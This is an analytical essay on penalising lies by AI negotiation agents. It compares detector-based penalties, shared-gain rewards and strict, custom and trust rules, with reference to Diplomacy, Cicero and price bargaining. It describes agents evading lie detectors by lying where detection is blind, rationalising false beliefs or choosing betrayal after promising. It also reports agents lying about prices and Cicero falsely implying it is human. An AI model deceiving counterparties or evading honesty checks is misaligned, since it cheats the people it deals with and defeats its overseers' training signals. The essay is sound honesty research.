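A detector that compares messages with the agent's current plan won't flag a promise that the agent intends to keep when it makes it. The Conditional Deviator in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments would have avoided a penalty based on this detector and kept its advantage, because it considered breaking a contract only after signing it.

This kind of penalty could favour agents that decide whether to betray an ally only after they have made their promises. A trainer could instead penalise every broken promise, but this would also punish an agent for responding sensibly to an attack or a changed position. The agent might then make fewer promises, just as the fruit seller stopped calling anything the best.

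If the penalty applies only to statements that the agent believes are false, an agent that can talk itself into a convenient belief could avoid it. In the main experiment of *Trilemma*, 20 agents made false claims after acknowledging in their written reasoning that the claims were false. Eighteen of them argued the doubt away before sending the claim, and 12 of those 18 ended up treating the claim as true. For claims about recorded facts, the trainer can avoid this problem by checking the claims against the records and ignoring what the agent believes.

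### Lying where the detector is blind

An average detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of lies. Of the 61 lies that Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could analyse. If all 19 lies it caught contained one, it caught about half of the lies with proposals and none of the others. At a 50% detection rate, a penalty of $0.44 would offset the rice seller's gain from lying, but no penalty is large enough if the lie is never detected. An agent trained against this detector could learn to replace false proposals with false excuses or declarations of loyalty.

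The fruit seller could avoid the penalty even more easily, because its detector recognised only "best" and "worst". In one printed dialogue, a seller trained without the penalty calls its oranges "the freshest i have today". The claim was true, but the detector would have missed it had it been false. Liao, Dong and colleagues did not report whether the penalised sellers made more claims of this kind, so the fall in detected falsehoods may overstate the fall in lying.

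Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with a lie detector can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector, depending partly on how many lies it catches.

A trainer could also rely on complaints from counterparties, but an agent may learn which of them it can fool. *Truthful AI* (2021), the proposal that inspired the fruit-seller experiment, warns that an AI system could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell experts the truth, leaving the experts with nothing to report. Random checks by someone with access to the facts would be harder to avoid, provided the agent could not tell which conversations they covered.

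### Rewarding the other side's gain

A trainer can also make lying less attractive by adding a share of the other party's gain to the agent's reward. Suppose the rice seller's score is her own profit plus w times the buyer's gain. Honesty then earns 0.50 + 0.50w. The lie works 90% of the time and leaves the buyer $0.20 when it does, so lying earns 0.72 + 0.18w. Honesty earns more when w is above about 0.69.

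This method needs no lie detector, and it also discourages misleading truths and feigned interest that cost the buyer money. But it makes even an honest agent a softer negotiator. With a weight w of 0.7 on the buyer's money, each extra dollar in the price is worth only 30 cents to the seller, who then has much less reason to hold out for a higher price. A business may not want an agent that values its customers' money almost as highly as its own. A penalty on false statements leaves the agent free to bargain hard by honest means.

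An agent rewarded for both sides' gains can still lie when it expects the lie to help the other side, or to persuade a reluctant buyer to accept a good deal. Liao, Dong and colleagues compared sellers whose goal was profit, the buyer's satisfaction or both, but did not report how often each type of seller lied.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Rewarding an agent for the accuracy of the other party's beliefs would cover lies, half-truths and misleading offers together, but it could also force the agent to reveal information it has good reason to keep private. The rice seller would score well by telling the buyer that she would accept $1.00, and he could then offer $1.10. A trainer could avoid this by deducting points when the buyer's beliefs become less accurate and giving none when they improve. The agent would then lose no points for staying silent, although it might again learn to say too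 little.

A false statement can also lead the listener to an accurate belief. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a small house with many bedrooms. If the seller falsely calls it big, the buyer may correctly infer that it has many bedrooms, which could matter more to him than its size. But a true remark about the number of bathrooms could mislead him about the bedrooms.

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) analyzes how the two kinds of penalty interact when the listener knows the speaker's incentives. In the model, a speaker wants the listener to think highly of her. She faces one penalty, weighted by c, when her report departs from the literal truth, and another, weighted by e, when the listener's belief departs from what she knows. The literal truth is an imperfect guide, just as a job applicant's grades only partly reflect her ability.

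Solving their equations for a simple case, in which the speaker knows her ability and the noise in her grades varies as much as ability itself, gives these results:

| Penalty on false statements (c) | Penalty on false beliefs (e) | Average exaggeration | Listener's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |

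Raising the penalty on false statements from 1 to 4 nearly eliminates exaggeration, but it leaves the listener less well informed, because the speaker sticks to her grades even when she knows they are misleading. Raising the penalty on false beliefs makes the speaker exaggerate more, but it leaves the listener better informed, because the exaggeration is predictable and the listener can subtract it. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore favour a high penalty on false beliefs with some tolerance for false statements.

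That conclusion holds only if the listener expects exaggeration and corrects for it. The untrained buyers in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment sometimes bid more than the goods were worth to them, which suggests they would not reliably make that correction. The exaggeration in the last row would give a trusting listener a false belief, and there would then be no case for tolerating it.

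## Which false statements to a counterparty should count

Before a trainer can penalize false statements, someone has to decide which ones should count. Negotiators don't treat them all alike. Suppose a home seller says that $90,000 is the lowest price she will accept, although she would take $80,000. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) concedes that this is a lie by standard definitions but argues that such bluffing typically isn't lying. People would be less forgiving of a seller who falsely denied that the roof leaked.

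Three main rules could determine which false statements count. A strict rule would penalise every false statement. A custom-based rule would exempt falsehoods that negotiators expect from each other by convention, such as a seller misstating the lowest price they would accept. A trust rule would exempt a falsehood if the speaker had not invited the listener to rely on it.

### Penalising every false statement

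Shoppers who haggle often learn how far to trust a trader's claims, but someone bargaining with an AI agent has little basis for that judgment. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent's honesty can change with the software around it, and a counterparty cannot see that software. An agent that negotiates by text also has no facial expression or tone of voice. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (2021) defends some lies by AI negotiators, but acknowledges that the lack of these signals matters and that people may trust a bot on every subject, including price.

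The number of conversations matters too. A market trader who gains 30 cents by overstating her costs does little harm, but an agent that did the same in a million sales would take $300,000 from its buyers. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic argues that honesty is even more important for its Claude models than for a person, because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential.

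The main objection is that an honest agent may serve its client badly. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* gives the example of a car dealer who truthfully states a minimum price of $32,000. The buyer assumes there is room to bargain, offers $26,000, and leaves feeling slighted when the dealer won't lower the price. The paper concludes that a chatbot that never lies can be worse for both sides than one that lies only when lying is acceptable.

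A lie could have saved this sale only if the buyer was really able to pay $32,000. Even then, the dealer could have avoided lying by asking for $36,000, saying nothing about his minimum, and coming down. A seller who names an asking price makes no claim about his limit, so a strict rule would not penalise him. There is also some evidence that agents can bargain hard without false claims. One of the buyers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained kept its whole price gain when the researchers removed its messages.

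An agent under a strict rule could decline to discuss its minimum, but it would have to decline every time. If it declined only when the true figure was awkward, its silence would reveal the figure.

The honest dealer struggled mainly because the buyer couldn't tell he was honest. If buyers knew that a developer penalised every false statement, they would have more reason to believe its agent when it named a minimum price. The agent can't earn that trust within one negotiation, so the developer would have to publish the rule and let outsiders test whether the agent follows it.

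### Exempting what custom allows

Albert Carr's well-known 1968 essay in the *Harvard Business Review*, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, defends bluffing in business. In the extracts in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr compares business to poker, where "cunning deception and concealment of one's strength and intentions" are vital and nobody thinks worse of the game for it. He argues that business likewise has its own standards of right and wrong. A teaching outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, includes his point that people who refuse to bluff put themselves at a serious disadvantage. When an AI agent bargains for a client, the client bears that disadvantage.

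*Of Dice and Men*, a reply to Carr, objects that he treats poker and games in general as interchangeable. Only some games allow bluffing, so even if business is a game, bluffing may not be allowed in it. The reply also says that Carr blurs the difference between business as a whole and business as one player sees it. A bluff may help the person who makes it without being necessary to business.

Poker players also choose to play, but someone who needs a car to get to work has to buy one from somebody, and may not know that the seller regards the conversation as a game.

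A trainer who adopted a rule based on custom would need a list of what custom allows, and American lawyers have a short one. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, forbids lawyers from knowingly lying to third parties about the law or a "material" fact. The official comment says that negotiators ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value, or a party's stated intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. The version in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1* adds that lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side.

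The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says that a specific, verifiable false claim, such as a misstated cost figure, goes beyond permissible posturing. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* is stricter. It omits the word "material", and its comment says that misleading half-truths can count as misrepresentations.

By Arizona's standard, the rice seller could falsely say that she won't accept less than $1.60, but not that the rice cost her $1.60. If the buyer believed both statements equally, they would have much the same effect on the price. The permitted lie can also lead to the forbidden one, because a buyer who hears that she won't go lower may well ask why.

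A custom rule would do little to change what an agent learns from a profit reward, because it would exempt lies about the reservation price. In bargaining over a single price, the reservation price is the main thing an agent has to lie about, so one of the most useful lies would go unpenalised. Under such a rule, the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained would have lost no points for falsely saying that it could "go no higher".

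### Exempting lies that breach no trust

The trust rule comes from *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, which argues that a lie is unethical when it breaches trust the speaker has invited. A speaker has invited trust in a statement if convention makes it reasonable for the listener to think so, whatever the speaker privately wants. For example, the honest dealer wanted the buyer to believe his minimum, but buyers in North America conventionally discount such claims.

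The paper contrasts two lies by a used-car dealer. In the first, he tells a customer that she can't buy the car anywhere in the area for less than $25,000, then offers it for $24,500. She replies that her budget is $20,000, which is also a lie. Neither takes the other's claim at face value, so the paper regards both lies as permissible. In the second, the dealer says that his mechanics recently certified the car's airbags, which they didn't. Customers normally rely on what a dealer says about safety, so this lie breaches trust.

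The paper also defends lies about price on more general grounds, arguing that negotiators can achieve their aims even if everyone tells such lies, that both sides know the risk, and that the lies tend to benefit both. The last claim is doubtful, because a seller who overstates their minimum price can drive away a buyer who would have paid the true minimum.

Whether a lie is permissible also depends on the culture. According to the paper, lying about price is permissible in the United States but not in a Scandinavian country, where negotiators may expect each other to disclose their preferences fully from the start. An agent that sells in both places would need different rules in each.

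A simple model in the paper shows why a lie might leave a knowledgeable listener unharmed. Suppose a seller exaggerates the value of a car by x, and buyers give her words a weight of α, between 0 and 1, when they estimate its value. Exaggerating costs her c(x), perhaps in lost reputation. She keeps exaggerating until the cost of one more dollar equals the gain from it:

c′(x) = α

For example, suppose α is 0.5 and the cost is x²/8, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. She then exaggerates by $2,000, at a cost of $500. Buyers who expect this subtract the $2,000 and aren't misled. If she told the truth, they would still subtract it, and their estimate would be $1,000 too low. A buyer who expected no exaggeration would overestimate the car's value by $1,000.

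An agent trained on a per-dialogue reward faces no reputational penalty, so c(x) is zero and nothing in the model limits how much the agent exaggerates. Only the risk that the buyer leaves would restrain it.

The model's buyers also know how much the seller lies on average, whereas the untrained buyers that overpaid in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment hardly corrected for the seller's incentives. Training on profit tends to reinforce lies most strongly when the listener corrects for them too little. A trusting person would often lose money in these cases, although under the paper's test it also matters whether the speaker invited the trust.

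The paper proposes several ways to find out what people expect from bots, though it reports no negotiation experiment of its own. Researchers could ask participants how strongly they believe a quoted price is the lowest available, or how surprised they would be to learn that another buyer had received a better offer. In a Wizard of Oz study, people would negotiate with what they believe is an AI seller while a hidden person operates all or part of it. Comparing the answers for human and AI sellers would show whether a lie about price that people disregard from a human dealer breaches their trust when it comes from an AI.

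The planned chatbot would receive a large penalty for unethical lies. Reinforcement learning could also reward it for permissible lies, which might be too rare in human conversations for it to learn by imitation. If the chatbot misjudged what a listener expected, that reward would have trained it to deceive someone who trusted it. The paper also proposes that the chatbot always tell the truth when "the assurance of trust" falls below a threshold. This seems backwards, since lying is worst when trust is high.

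An appendix restates the test in terms of behaviour, to avoid deciding whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions. A system lies impermissibly if it systematically sends a false report together with a signal that assures the listener it is not lying. A trainer could look for the false report and the signal in a transcript, but would still need to know which signals people take as an assurance.

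### Legal duties and developers' own rules

Fraud law resembles the trust rule. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* notes that common-law fraud requires the victim to have relied on the false statement, and that car buyers don't reasonably rely on what a dealer says about his lowest price. If people came to rely reasonably on a bot's statements about price, the bot's owner would have a weaker defence against a fraud claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act separately prohibits deceptive practices in commerce.

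Rule 4.1 governs lawyers, so it doesn't directly bind an AI sales agent. The agent's developer may have its own rules, and two large developers have published theirs.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should help the people it works for while avoiding "actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". This ban on deceptive actions is closer to the strict rule than to the custom rule. The chapter on *Avoiding harm* covers conflicts between a user's wishes and the wellbeing of third parties, who would include a counterparty. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

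OpenAI's rules are easier to change. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The October edition (2025), like the February edition, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February edition, lists "Do not lie" among the user-level rules, which are defaults. Such a default is like a strict rule that a business could relax for its own negotiating agent.

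A model can break a published rule. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent selling a loaf of bread lied about its lowest price.

Park and colleagues propose that laws that sort AI systems by risk should class any system capable of deception as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess and reduce the risks, keep records, provide human oversight, and meet standards for transparency, robustness and security. Park and colleagues also call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require AI systems and their outputs to be clearly distinguishable from humans and human work. They want more funding for research on detecting and reducing deception.

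The risk classes would cover a great many systems, because every model for which Zhu and colleagues published a lie rate told some lies, and a poker program that bluffs is also capable of deception. Classifying these systems as high risk would make developers document the problem, but they still wouldn't know whether to penalise a false minimum price. Under bot-or-not laws, a buyer would at least know that the seller is a machine. The proposed surveys could show whether the buyer would then trust its claims less or more.

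### Four statements under the three rules

The table shows how the rules apply to four false statements. The custom rule follows the lawyers' standard, including Arizona's limit on verifiable claims, for the first three statements and the rules of the game for the last.

| Statement | Strict rule | Custom rule | Trust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't go below $1.60," from a seller who would accept $1.00 | Penalise | Allow | Allow if buyers expect such claims to be inflated |
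| "Another buyer has offered $1.80," when there is no other buyer | Penalise | Penalise | Depends on whether buyers rely on such claims |
| "I need the books," from an agent that gets no points for them | Penalise | Allow | Allow unless the other side expects full disclosure |
| "I'll support your move into Belgium," from a Diplomacy player planning to attack it | Penalise | Allow | Allow if all the players know that lying is permitted |

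An invented rival offer is the hardest case for the trust rule. Whether a rival offer exists is a matter of fact, like the state of the airbags, and a buyer may reasonably believe the claim. But the paper's example of a permissible price lie also contains a factual claim, that the car costs at least $25,000 anywhere in the area. If buyers dismiss that claim as sales talk, they might dismiss a rival offer too. Arizona's test gives a clearer answer, because a rival offer either exists or doesn't.

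Whether a rule penalises an agent for pretending to want something depends on the agent's wording. "I need the books" is an assertion, so a strict rule would penalise it, but under the lawyers' comment it would probably count as an estimate of value. "Give me the books" is an offer and asserts nothing, so none of the three rules would penalise it. The same is true of the Facebook agent's opening request for books it didn't want.

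The case for an exemption is strongest for games. Diplomacy players know that nobody has to keep a promise, and they have chosen to play on those terms. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* says that a promise normally invites trust, but that the rules of Diplomacy largely remove that invitation. A trainer could apply the strict rule to dealings with the public and lift it only for games in which every player has accepted that others may lie. Nobody knows how much people discount a bot's claims, so a broader exemption would rest on a guess.

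Some lies told during a game are not part of the game. When Cicero explained a server failure by saying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, it falsely implied that it was human. Its opponents had accepted the risk of lies about alliances, but Meta had not told them which games included an AI player. The trust rule could therefore penalise the excuse while allowing a false promise of support. Meta defended Cicero by saying that it never intentionally lied. If a developer tells players before a game that its agent is honest, it invites them to trust the agent's promises, and a lie that the rules allow then breaches that trust.
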